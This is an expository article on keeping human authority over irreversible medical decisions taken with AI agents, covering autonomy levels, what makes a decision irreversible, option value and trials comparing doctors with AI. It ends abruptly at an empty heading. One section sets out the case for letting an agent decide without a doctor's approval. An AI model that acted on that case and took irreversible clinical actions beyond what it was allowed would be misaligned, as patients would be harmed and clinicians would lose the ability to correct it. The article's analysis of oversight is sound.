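# Human Authority over Irreversible Medical Decisions Made with AI Agents

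## What do AI agents do in medicine, and what does it mean to keep authority over them?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, uses tools such as databases and ordering systems, and can take actions as well as give advice. In medicine, those actions range from booking an appointment to ordering a drug or renewing a prescription. For decades, hospitals have used programs that advise clinicians, and bad advice harms nobody until a person acts on it. An agent can act without waiting for a person unless someone has built in a step for approval. That step matters most before an irreversible decision, one whose main effect on the patient can't be reversed, or only with great difficulty or harm. Much of the debate about medical agents is therefore about who must agree before an agent carries out such a decision, and whether that person has a real chance to refuse.

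### Agents and decision support

Decision support, the older kind of medical software, informs or advises a clinician, who then decides and acts. A typical example is a chest X-ray model, which takes in an image and returns a likely diagnosis. A radiologist then decides what to do. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) contrasts such models with an agent whose task is to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (treatment with blood thinners, which prevent clots but make bleeding more likely). The agent would retrieve the guidelines, assess the bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule.

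In a fuller version of the example, the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular tests of how slowly the blood clots. The agent reads each result and looks at the trend. When the number drifts, it searches for a cause, such as a new medicine, a missed dose or a change of diet. It sends an urgent alert for a critical value and schedules a review for a borderline one. A human must consent before any dose changes. Dinc and Ardic offer these examples as illustrations, not as reports of a running system.

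The research literature defines agents more loosely. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four features: a loop in which earlier results shape later steps, calls to outside tools, memory from one step to the next, or several modules that divide the work. A program can have all four and still only make suggestions, and the survey's autonomy scale begins with such "suggest-only" systems. When the concern is irreversible actions, the definition has to include the power to act, and by that definition suggest-only systems are multi-step decision support. The looser definition can also inflate the amount of "agentic AI" that hospitals report having.

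### The parts of a clinical decision

Treating a patient involves gathering the facts, making a diagnosis, proposing a treatment, deciding on it, carrying it out and following up. Suppose a man on warfarin has a test showing that his blood is clotting too slowly. An agent could collect his results and drug list, find that he started an antibiotic last week, conclude that the antibiotic is interfering with the warfarin, and draft a lower dose with an early repeat test. His doctor then reads the draft and accepts, changes or rejects it, and this decision is the only step the agent doesn't perform. Once the doctor approves a dose, the agent could enter it, message the patient, book the test and check the result when it arrives.

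Xu and colleagues describe the same division more formally. They separate recommendation, authorisation and execution, with a licensed clinician as the decision-maker of record. In the systems they reviewed, high-risk or irreversible actions consistently still required human approval.

A doctor who makes the final decision has less control than she appears to if the agent has done all the work leading up to it. If the agent missed a note that the patient had a stomach bleed last month, she would approve a dose while misunderstanding its risk. She has real authority over the dose only if she has the time and a reason to check the record herself.

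### Authority, oversight and accountability

Authority is the power to decide, refuse and stop an action, with enough time and information to use it. Oversight is watching, and accountability is having to answer for the action afterwards to the patient, an employer, a licensing board or a court.

If a hospital makes one physician responsible for every order an agent places overnight, and she first sees the list at seven in the morning, she is accountable for orders she didn't watch and couldn't have stopped. A live screen in the on-call room would give her oversight, but she would have authority only if she could hold an order before a nurse gave the drug and knew enough about the patient to judge whether she should.

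Professional norms mostly hold whoever signs accountable. Xu and colleagues assign clinical responsibility to the professional who approves the treatment, and responsibility for the record to the person whose authorisation finalises it. A signature is therefore good evidence of who will answer for a decision, but not of who made it. Answering for a decision afterwards also requires records that many hospitals may not have. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on software that health workers build with AI, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days.

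Patients seem to care whether their doctor can intervene. In a West Health-Gallup poll of 5,330 American adults, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override those decisions, while only 9% would want AI to decide without a doctor's review (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

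### Five roles for the person in charge

How much authority a person has depends on the role the software leaves them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they rank agents on five levels by what the user does. They illustrate every level with the same office task, a report on the economic effects of generative AI, keeping the model, tools and request the same. The table applies the same levels to an imaginary warfarin clinic.

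| User's role | What the user can do | In a warfarin clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | The doctor goes through the results herself and asks the agent to summarise a patient's drug list |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks; can edit the agent's work or take it over | A pharmacist gives the agent the stable patients, keeps the difficult ones and rewrites its notes |
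| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over | The agent runs the week's plan and asks the doctor how cautious to be with a frail patient |
| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off | The agent handles every result and asks the doctor to confirm each dose change |
| Observer | Reads the logs; can switch the whole agent off | The agent changes doses by itself and the doctor reads the log in the evening |

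Moving from consultant to approver reduces the user's say more than the names suggest. In Feng and colleagues' office example, the agent may ask a consultant what they want from the report, but by the time it turns to an approver it has already picked a format and only needs a yes. In the clinic, an agent might ask a consultant how they weigh this woman's risk of a bleed against her risk of a stroke, but ask an approver only to confirm a 4 mg dose. Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged approver will rubber-stamp, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. They think the approver's role is ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, and the operator's is well suited to high-stakes expert work. A hospital that lets an agent run and promises a clinician's approval for anything serious is using the approver's role for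 high-stakes decisions, which is nearly the opposite of what they suggest.

An observer can monitor the agent but has almost no authority over it. The observer's only control is an emergency switch that stops all of the agent's activity, so a doctor who disagrees with one dose must either allow it or halt the service for every patient in the clinic.

The scheme has a gap in medicine. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be a patient or another program. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, so the chatbot is the medical agent's user. An agent could therefore stop and wait for its user's approval, as designed, without any clinician knowing about the case. For medical decisions, the rule has to specify which human must approve.

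A human *in the loop* approves each action before it happens, while a human *on the loop* watches and can step in or review afterwards. The approver in the table is in the loop for dose changes and, at best, on the loop for everything else the agent does. A vendor's claim of "human in the loop" therefore means little unless we know which actions require a human's approval first.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical agents into three levels. At the lowest level, the agent makes suggestions and a clinician confirms them. At the middle level, the agent divides up a task and uses its own tools, but a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At the top level, the agent runs a whole workflow and hands only the exceptions to humans, which is called escalation. The weakness of escalation is that a case the agent gets wrong without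 any sign of doubt may never reach a person.

### Autonomy is a setting

How much an agent may do on its own is a design decision, separate from how well it performs. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a narrow, simple task. Feng and colleagues therefore argue against reading these ladders as a forecast that agents will gain autonomy as they improve.

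They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to carry out an intended action, which depends largely on the agent's tools. A program that runs all night unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. An agent that can use a hospital's ordering system but must ask before each order has low autonomy and high agency. A hospital can therefore limit an agent by requiring approval or by withholding the tool. For irreversible actions, withholding the tool is the more reliable protection because it works even when the approver is tired.

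An agent's autonomy is logically separate from its capability, so an agent need not run alone just because it has become good enough to do so. The two are harder to keep separate in practice. To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it passes a set score. An agent that passes unaided counts as level five. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to its capability than to how much autonomy it was designed to have. Hospitals could easily start letting capability determine autonomy too, because every approval takes a clinician's time and seems more wasteful the more often the agent is right.

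Someone also has to choose the setting, and that person may not be the clinician it affects. In March 2026 Epic, a leading maker of electronic health records, announced Agent Factory, a platform for building agents without writing code. According to *The VIBE-HI framework*, any member of a health system's staff can configure it.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

AI is now common in American medicine, mostly for decision support or paperwork. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers collected from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025. They found that 81% used AI, 73% to write notes from recorded consultations, 54% for clinical decision support and 41% to recommend treatments. Their list of 16 uses did not include agents.

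Physicians describe similar habits. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% had at least one AI application in their practice. The Association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who are unsure which tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI for help with diagnosis. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that more than half of physicians were using AI daily by November, according to a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors that has its own AI products.

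Estimates of how many healthcare organisations use AI agents vary widely. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* presents a survey of health-system executives, published in January 2026, in which 43% were piloting or testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows. In McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare*, 19% of healthcare leaders reported that their organisations had implemented agents and another 51% that they had reached proof of concept, but the respondents included insurers and technology firms. In Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), 52.7% of a hand-picked panel of 182 operators had at least one live agentic workflow, though the company warns against treating the panel as a national sample.

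Some of the spread may be real growth over the year, but more of it probably comes from who answered and what they took "agentic" to mean. All three publishers also sell software, advice or reports to this market. Only 36.8% of the Black Book panel rated their organisations very or fully ready to govern AI that acts within set policies while people manage the exceptions, a figure that bears more directly on authority.

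The AI agents now used in medicine mostly do administrative work. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, list products that answer billing questions, schedule appointments and take front-desk calls. Cohere Health says it processes more than 12 million requests a year for prior authorisation (an insurer's advance agreement to cover a treatment) and automatically approves 90% of them. Xu, Ko and Kvedar point out that such agents could also find grounds to refuse requests. In clinical care, *Agentic AI in Dermatology* describes agents at Ochsner Health, a Louisiana health system, that continuously review the patient lists of primary-care practices. The same article reports that Duke Health plans to use agents in cardiology but does not yet do so. In February 2026, Oracle Health gave its clinical agent the ability to create orders autonomously, which brings it close to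 treating patients rather than drafting for clinicians, but the release doesn't show how many hospitals have turned the feature on.

Much other work exists only as demonstrations. SUFIA, a prototype assistant for surgical robots, turns a surgeon's spoken commands into plans for the robot. In early physical trials it lifted a needle every time and handed it over in half the attempts. Of the 29 agents that Xu, Ko and Kvedar tabulate, 20 had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none of the other nine had evidence of an effect on patients' outcomes. A larger survey by Xu, Li and colleagues covers 223 studies, of which 103 relied mainly on standard test sets and 38 on simulations. Six were pilot deployments and six were prospective studies with real patients. That search ended in October 2025, so it misses recent work in a fast-moving field. But Zhu and colleagues, whose search of mainly imaging agents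 ran to June 2026, still found no system that fully operates at their top level. Outside imaging, Utah has gone further with one narrow task, renewing prescriptions, in a set of pilots.

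## Which medical decisions cannot be undone?

Whether a decision counts as irreversible depends on how hard it would be to undo its main effect on the patient. Suppose a doctor orders an injection. For a few minutes she can cancel the order with no effect on the patient. Once a nurse has given the drug, she can still correct the record, but the drug is already in his blood. The injection is the point of no return, after which stopping no longer restores the earlier options.

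How reversible an action is depends on what it would take to undo it, regardless of who authorised it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, draw this distinction for agents in public administration, ranking an agent's powers partly by how hard its actions are to reverse. A pending case note that an official can still amend ranks below a submitted filing, which can be withdrawn only through a formal cancellation or an appeal. Requiring human approval lowers the agent's autonomy but doesn't make its actions any easier to reverse. In medicine, an amputation is just as irreversible when a surgeon has approved it, whereas if an agent reschedules a routine blood test without approval, a phone call can fix it.

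Whether an action can be undone also depends on the setting. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, which they consider reversible, with one that sends commands to a chemical process, which they don't. Clinical software mixes both kinds of action, often on the same screen. Zheng and colleagues also write that reversibility decreases as agents gain autonomy, which confuses how easily an error can be corrected with how likely someone is to notice it in time. A wrong warfarin dose entered at noon is equally easy to correct whoever entered it, but more autonomy lowers the chance that somebody notices before the patient swallows the tablet.

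### How reversible is reversible enough?

Philosophers and doctors have argued for decades about what "irreversible" means, because many laws define death as the irreversible loss of certain functions. Molina Pérez (2022), in *Brain death debates*, distinguishes absolute irreversibility, which no present or future technology could overcome, from relative irreversibility, which depends on the time, the place and the means available. For example, most cardiac arrests were irreversible in the nineteenth century, before doctors knew how to resuscitate patients.

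The relative sense of irreversibility is the useful one for a hospital. A city hospital may be able to counter an overdose of a blood thinner with an antidote that a rural clinic doesn't stock, so an order that is reversible at the hospital can be irreversible at the clinic. A single national list of irreversible actions would miss such differences.

The definition must also specify which effects count. Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes and pass a current through part of the brain, is often described as reversible because doctors can switch off the current. Critics object that inserting the electrodes can permanently damage tissue. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, replies that a procedure's overall reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on how many of its effects are reversible and how much those effects matter. Every operation leaves a scar, and nothing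 can change the fact that it took place. If such things counted, all surgery would be irreversible and the word would not help to sort decisions. The definition therefore refers to the main effect.

Pugh also distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from those that somebody can control. A cold goes away by itself, but nobody can end it on demand, whereas a doctor can stop the current at once. Similarly, a patient who reacts badly to a daily tablet can stop taking it the next day. An injection designed to last a month is also temporary, but it is close to irreversible while it lasts, because a patient who reacts badly may have to live with the reaction for weeks while doctors can only treat the symptoms.

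### Severity, urgency and the patient's values

Irreversibility, severity, urgency and dependence on values are easy to confuse because irreversible decisions often have all four properties, but each can occur without the others. Severity is how much a decision affects the patient. Urgency is how soon the chance to decide runs out. A decision depends on values when the right answer depends on what the patient cares about.

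Removing a harmless mole that catches on a man's shirt is irreversible, but it matters little, can wait and rarely troubles anyone. A muscle relaxant given for a planned operation has a severe effect, since the patient would die without a ventilator until the drug wears off. But the effect is temporary, the date was fixed weeks ago, and his values hardly affect whether the operation requires the drug. Giving him an anti-sickness drug at the end of the same operation is urgent because it works best before he wakes, but without it he would only have an unpleasant afternoon. The choice between a hay fever tablet that works well and a weaker one that doesn't make him sleepy depends almost entirely on his values, but he can switch next week.

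Each property calls for a different protection. A severe decision needs accurate judgement, an urgent one needs someone available to make it, one that depends on values needs the patient to take part, and an irreversible one has to be right the first time.

Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to how much human attention an action deserves. As Pugh points out, a scar and a lost limb are both permanent, but they affect a person's wellbeing very differently. If a hospital required a doctor's approval for every irreversible action, its doctors would have to approve mole removals and would have less attention left for amputations.

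### Six hard cases

The table applies the definition to six decisions that an agent might one day prepare, recommend or carry out.

| Decision | What remains possible afterwards | Irreversible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amputating a foot | A prosthesis may restore walking, but not the foot | Yes |
| Sterilisation | Surgeons can sometimes reconnect the tubes, and fertility treatment may help, but neither guarantees a child | Yes, because reversal is costly and uncertain |
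| Withdrawing life support | Staff can restart the ventilator for a short time | Yes, but the point of no return comes after the machine stops |
| Giving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke | Staff can stop the infusion and treat a bleed, but can't restore the brain tissue it destroys | Yes, and withholding the drug can be too |
| Renewing an anticoagulant | The patient can stop the tablets, and their effect fades within days | Usually not, though a bleed in the meantime may be |
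| Disclosing a genetic result | Counselling may help, but the patient can't unlearn the result | Yes, while a short delay usually isn't |

Withdrawing life support can become irreversible some time after staff carry it out. *When are you dead enough to be a donor?*, a paper on organ donation, notes that staff could still restart the ventilator five minutes after the heart and breathing have stopped, or even substantially later, and that in some cases circulation and breathing would resume. Restarting it wouldn't return the patient to their earlier condition, however, because the brain suffers more damage with every minute without oxygen. A family that changes its mind therefore has less time than the possibility of restarting the ventilator suggests.

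The anticoagulant is the hardest case for the definition. Renewing the prescription thins the patient's blood only while they take the tablets, so its main effect is reversible. But renewing it can lead to a bleed in the brain, and refusing to renew it can lead to a stroke. If a small chance of permanent harm made a decision irreversible, nearly all prescribing would be irreversible, since even a common antibiotic occasionally kills someone with an allergy.

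A renewal is better described as a reversible decision that carries a risk of irreversible harm. It can be reversed before the harm occurs, but only if someone checks on the patient in time. A three-month supply with a blood test halfway through is easier to reverse than a twelve-month supply with no check, though both are recorded as "renewed". Anyone deciding whether an agent may renew such a drug on its own should ask how long the supply lasts and who will see the patient before it runs out.

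Disclosing a genetic result cannot be undone, but a rule that covers only physical harm would miss it because disclosure doesn't change the body. An agent that posts results to patients' phones could tell a woman at two in the morning that she carries the gene for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder. Her brother would then learn something about his own risk, perhaps without wanting to. When nothing depends on her knowing sooner, holding the result until Monday's appointment is the reversible choice, because a clinician can still disclose it then.

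### Decisions not to act

Failing to act can close off an option as completely as an operation can. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* quotes an example from the philosopher Marquis. Joe's heart stops, and Fred, a physician standing next to him, refuses to resuscitate him because Joe is a rival, although resuscitation would have worked. Joe's loss of circulation is reversible for several minutes, but it becomes permanent because Fred does nothing.

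The physician James Bernat's distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" explains what went wrong. As *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* summarises it, an irreversible loss is one that no known technology can restore, whatever anyone intends. A permanent loss won't reverse on its own, and treatment won't reverse it because someone has decided not to treat it. If the two words meant the same thing, Fred could claim that Joe was beyond help as soon as he refused to help him.

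An AI agent can also cause irreversible harm by omission, without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent sorts incoming messages and puts a man's report of a numb arm in the queue for tomorrow. If he is having a stroke, doctors can give him a clot-dissolving drug only within the first few hours. By morning it will be too late, although no person decided to withhold the drug. A rule that the agent must ask before taking irreversible actions wouldn't help, because the agent never proposed an action. To prevent such omissions, each case needs a deadline and a person who is alerted before it passes.

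An insurer can reverse a refused authorisation without being able to reverse its effect on the patient, so the decision and its effect need separate tests of reversibility. Suppose an insurer's AI agent declines to cover a scan, the patient appeals, and a reviewer overturns the refusal seven weeks later. The insurer has completely reversed its decision, but if the scan then finds a tumour that has spread during those weeks, nobody can reverse the effect on the patient.

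### Small steps that add up

Some irreversible losses come from a series of reversible decisions, and no one ever decides on the loss itself. For example, an agent might manage an elderly woman's recovery after a fall. It cancels one physiotherapy session because she is tired, renews her sleeping tablets, postpones the next session because the therapist is ill, and releases her home-help slot to someone who can use it that week. A reviewer who checked each step separately would approve it, and a nurse could reverse it that day with a phone call. But five weeks later the woman is too weak to stand, and she may never live at home again.

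The effects of brain stimulation may become harder to reverse the longer treatment continues. Pugh describes a group of patients with movement disorders who kept some of the benefit when doctors switched off the current after more than four and a half years, which hadn't happened in an earlier study after six months. The researchers suggested that long stimulation had reorganised the brain, so the treatment may have become irreversible over the years even though each day of it was reversible. Pugh isn't troubled by this, since the lasting effect was a benefit and patients had years in which to stop. The same slow change would be more worrying if it were harmful and nobody was reviewing the patient.

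Drug resistance can also make a treatment decision irreversible. *The Timing and Probability of Treatment Switch under Cost Uncertainty* describes an older dispute about when to start HIV treatment. Some doctors wanted to start a powerful combination of drugs early to slow the disease. Others feared that the virus would become resistant to those drugs and related ones, leaving fewer options for later. Patients could stop taking the drugs at any time, but stopping wouldn't reverse the resistance. Large trials have since favoured starting early.

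Assessments should therefore often cover a whole course of care. A clinic could record which options a patient has at the start, such as going home or taking a second drug, and have someone check periodically whether those options are still available.

### When waiting is worth it

People facing an irreversible decision should sometimes wait, but not always. In the 1970s, economists studying environmental decisions worked out when waiting makes sense. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of land when development is permanent and its future costs are uncertain. They found that keeping the choice open has extra value, now known as option value.

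In a hypothetical example, a man with diabetes has a badly infected foot, and his doctors think it is as likely to heal as not. They can amputate today, commit today to keeping the foot, or wait a week for a test that will show whether it will heal. The numbers below are ratings, from 0 to 100, of how good each result would be for him. Another patient might rate the results differently.

| Choice | If the foot would heal | If it would not | Average |
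| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amputate today | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Commit today to keeping the foot | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Wait a week, then choose | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Wait a week while the infection spreads | 90 | 20 | 55 |

If the doctors had to commit today, they would amputate, because that is worth 60 and committing to keep the foot is worth 50. But waiting lets them keep the foot if it will heal and remove it if it won't. Amputating next week is worth 50, a little less than amputating today, because the man will have been ill for longer. Waiting is worth 70 on average, so it is the best choice. In the last row, the infection spreads quickly, so a later amputation must be higher up the leg and the man is much sicker. That amputation is worth only 20, which brings the average for waiting down to 55. This is less than the 60 for amputating today, so the doctors should operate now.

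In *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler and Fisher set out the general form of the argument. Suppose a piece of land is left undeveloped for now. Let B(0, θ) be the later benefit of still leaving it undeveloped, and B(1, θ) the later benefit of developing it then, where θ is currently unknown. Someone who will learn θ before making the later choice can pick the better option for each value of θ, so their expected benefit is E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}]. Someone who won't learn it can only pick the option with the higher expected benefit, which gives max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}. Option value is the first quantity minus the second, and it can never be negative.

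For the foot, 0 means keeping it and 1 means amputating next week. With the test, and leaving out the spreading infection, the best choices average 70. Without the test, either choice next week averages 50, so the option value is 20. All of it comes from the test, so if the doctors would learn nothing new in a week, waiting would be worth 50 and they should amputate today.

Few tests are always right. If this one is right with probability q, whatever the true answer is, waiting is worth 30 + 40q. That exceeds 60 only when q is above 0.75, so a test that is right 70% of the time doesn't justify a week's delay, even with the slower infection. With a perfect test, waiting is better as long as the later amputation is worth more than 30.

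*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule of thumb for investing in factories that applies equally well to amputating a foot. It is better to commit now only if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the chance that committing is a mistake multiplied by the size of that mistake. Amputating today has a one-in-two chance of being a mistake that reduces the value of the result from 90 to 60, an expected loss of 15. Waiting loses 10 in the half of cases where the foot has to be amputated anyway, an expected loss of 5, so the doctors should wait. If the infection spreads, waiting loses 40 in half the cases, an expected loss of 20, so they should operate. Bernanke adds that uncertainty is no reason to wait if nobody expects it to decrease soon.

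In the forest model, waiting keeps both choices open, because the owner can always develop the forest next year. This is often not true in medicine. The man with the infected foot may lose his leg or his life if it is left untreated, so waiting can be irreversible too. Irreversibility is a reason to delay only when the doctors will learn something useful in the meantime and the delay will do little harm.

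*The Option Value of Life* extends the reasoning to death. Staying alive can be in a person's interest even when, on average, she can't expect her life to go better, because death ends every later choice. For a family deciding whether to keep a relative on a ventilator, this is a reason to continue for a few days if the outlook will be clearer by then, but a much weaker one if the doctors won't learn anything more.

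Doctors have long used the same logic under the name of watchful waiting. Driffield and Smith (2007), in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, modelled it for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and that surgeons can repair. In their model, the patient's condition may be better, worse or the same at each check. Working backwards from the last check, they found that the best policy is to discharge patients who would gain very little from treatment, treat those who would gain a lot and keep watching the rest.

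Even a small option value can change a decision. Mäler and Fisher describe a plan for a national park in Thailand in which option value made up only 1.6% of the total value. Counting it moved one plot from development to preservation, and ignoring it would have halved the local parkland. In medicine, a small option value could likewise decide between two treatments that look almost equally good.

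Reversible decisions let people learn without waiting. *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment* finds that when a health system cannot reverse its adoption of a new treatment, delaying adoption for a trial is worthwhile if the value of the information exceeds the cost of obtaining it plus the losses to patients who go without the treatment meanwhile. If the system can reverse its decision, it may do better to adopt the treatment and run the trial at the same time, though high reversal costs make this less attractive. A doctor does something similar when she starts a patient on a blood pressure tablet today and checks the patient in two weeks. An agent that could start the tablet and reliably stop it if the follow-up reading showed a problem would need much less supervision for that step than for anything in the amputation case.

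Often nobody knows whether a step is reversible. Mäler and Fisher show that it is then best to do less than if the step were certainly reversible, and even less as irreversibility becomes more likely. This holds even when no new information is coming, unlike the argument for waiting. For a drug that might permanently damage the kidneys, the result supports prescribing a lower dose, or a one-month supply instead of a full year's.

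## Why keep the decision with a human if the agent is more accurate?

A doctor who must approve an irreversible step may catch a mistake, which is the obvious reason to require approval. That reason weakens as the agent makes fewer mistakes, and it fails if the doctor overrules more good decisions than bad ones. In several studies since 2024, AI working alone has outscored doctors working with its help. The case for keeping the decision with a human therefore needs either evidence that humans improve these decisions or a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy.

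### The case for letting the agent decide

The more accurate an agent is, the harder it is for a doctor to improve on its choices, even if her own judgement stays as good as before. Suppose an agent chooses the right treatment for 97 patients in 100, and a doctor who reviews every choice corrects half of the wrong ones. She corrects 1.5 choices in 100 on average. If all mistakes are equally bad, her review does more harm than good once she overrules more than 1.5 of the 97 right choices, or about 1 in 65. If the agent improves to 99 in 100 and she still corrects half of its mistakes, that threshold falls to about 1 in 200.

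The agent may also be more consistent. A doctor may judge the last patient of a night shift differently from the first, whereas software doesn't tire. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that combines several language models (the software behind chatbots) to manage rare diseases. When they ran it three times on the same 500 cases, its risk scores barely changed, with an agreement of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

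Other systems are less consistent. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) changed details of their test cases that should not have affected the advice, and every model did worse. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed a professor of medicine who had asked a group of AI agents which clinical trials a patient could join. For the same patient and question, the agents sometimes found four trials and sometimes none.

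The most persuasive argument for autonomy concerns patients who can't get a doctor. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the AI care company Counsel Health, writes in the Los Angeles Times that Americans are often choosing "between AI and nothing". He describes patients who can't refill an essential medicine, and others whose urinary infections reach the kidneys before anyone treats them. For these patients, an agent somewhat worse than a good doctor could still be a large improvement.

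Wu and colleagues tried to measure the harm of doing nothing. Specialists rated the possible actions in 100 cases where a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Following an AI system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the advice left something out. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. Even the worst system was rated safer than doing nothing, though these are ratings of written cases, not counts of injured patients.

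The access argument is strongest for refills and simple infections, which are Zikry's examples. A patient who needs an amputation is usually already in a hospital with a surgeon, so she would have a human to make the decision even without the agent.

### What happens when doctors work with AI

Much of the debate goes back to a late 2023 trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024). Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, and the others had only their usual references. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to the physicians' scores, with an adjusted gain of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). But GPT-4 alone scored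 far higher than either group.

Goh and colleagues warn against treating this result as support for autonomous diagnosis. Clinicians had already examined the patients, picked out the relevant facts and written them up. The formal comparison was also between GPT-4 alone and physicians working without it. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30. We also don't know why the physicians who used GPT-4 gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

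The pattern extends beyond medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Adding a human lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was the better partner, and adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when the human was better.

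Two tasks from one of these experiments suggest why. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds, while people and the AI together were right 69% and 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a generalist who approves the work of a specialist-level agent is unlikely to improve it.

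Later trials found that AI can help doctors more than it did in Goh's trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on deciding what to do for a patient rather than on diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate with doctors on diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the AI helped whether it gave its opinion first or second, but the trial didn't show that doctor and AI together were better than the AI alone.

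Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial in April 2026 with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Each of 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI help improved their plans, but the plans still scored below many AI systems working alone. When physicians used GPT-5.4, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average and often left out its good advice. Adding all its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's own, so the physicians knew things it had missed.

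The comparison with AI alone wasn't randomised, and the scoring may have disadvantaged the physicians. Doctors writing to colleagues tend not to spell out obvious steps, but the AI grader checked each plan against a list of actions and often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the system they tested, found a wider gap. They gave 23 physicians from ten hospitals 1,287 past cases, of which 371 involved a rare disease. Success meant getting a case right at every stage, from first suspicion to prognosis. The physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Rare diseases made up 29% of the cases, but Chen and colleagues estimate that they affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the population, so a doctor whose habits suit an ordinary clinic would have suspected them too seldom.

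The table lists two of these studies alongside *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), which tested 11 radiologists. The rows use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Measure | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues | Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
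| Chen and colleagues | Rare cases right at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* | Balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on each type of case) | 69.8% | 74.3% | 82.4% |

The brain tumour study also reversed the usual roles by giving the radiologists' input to the model, which produced the best result of all, 84.1%. The radiologists' input was useful, but it was more useful when the model made the final decision.

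Some doctors trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of 227 radiologists. Seeing the model's output didn't raise the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

These results are good evidence that AI alone can outperform a doctor who uses it, at least on cases already written up or selected. They are weaker evidence about patients on a ward. They also provide clearer support for asking clinicians what they know than for letting them make the final decision.

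### Irreversible mistakes count for more

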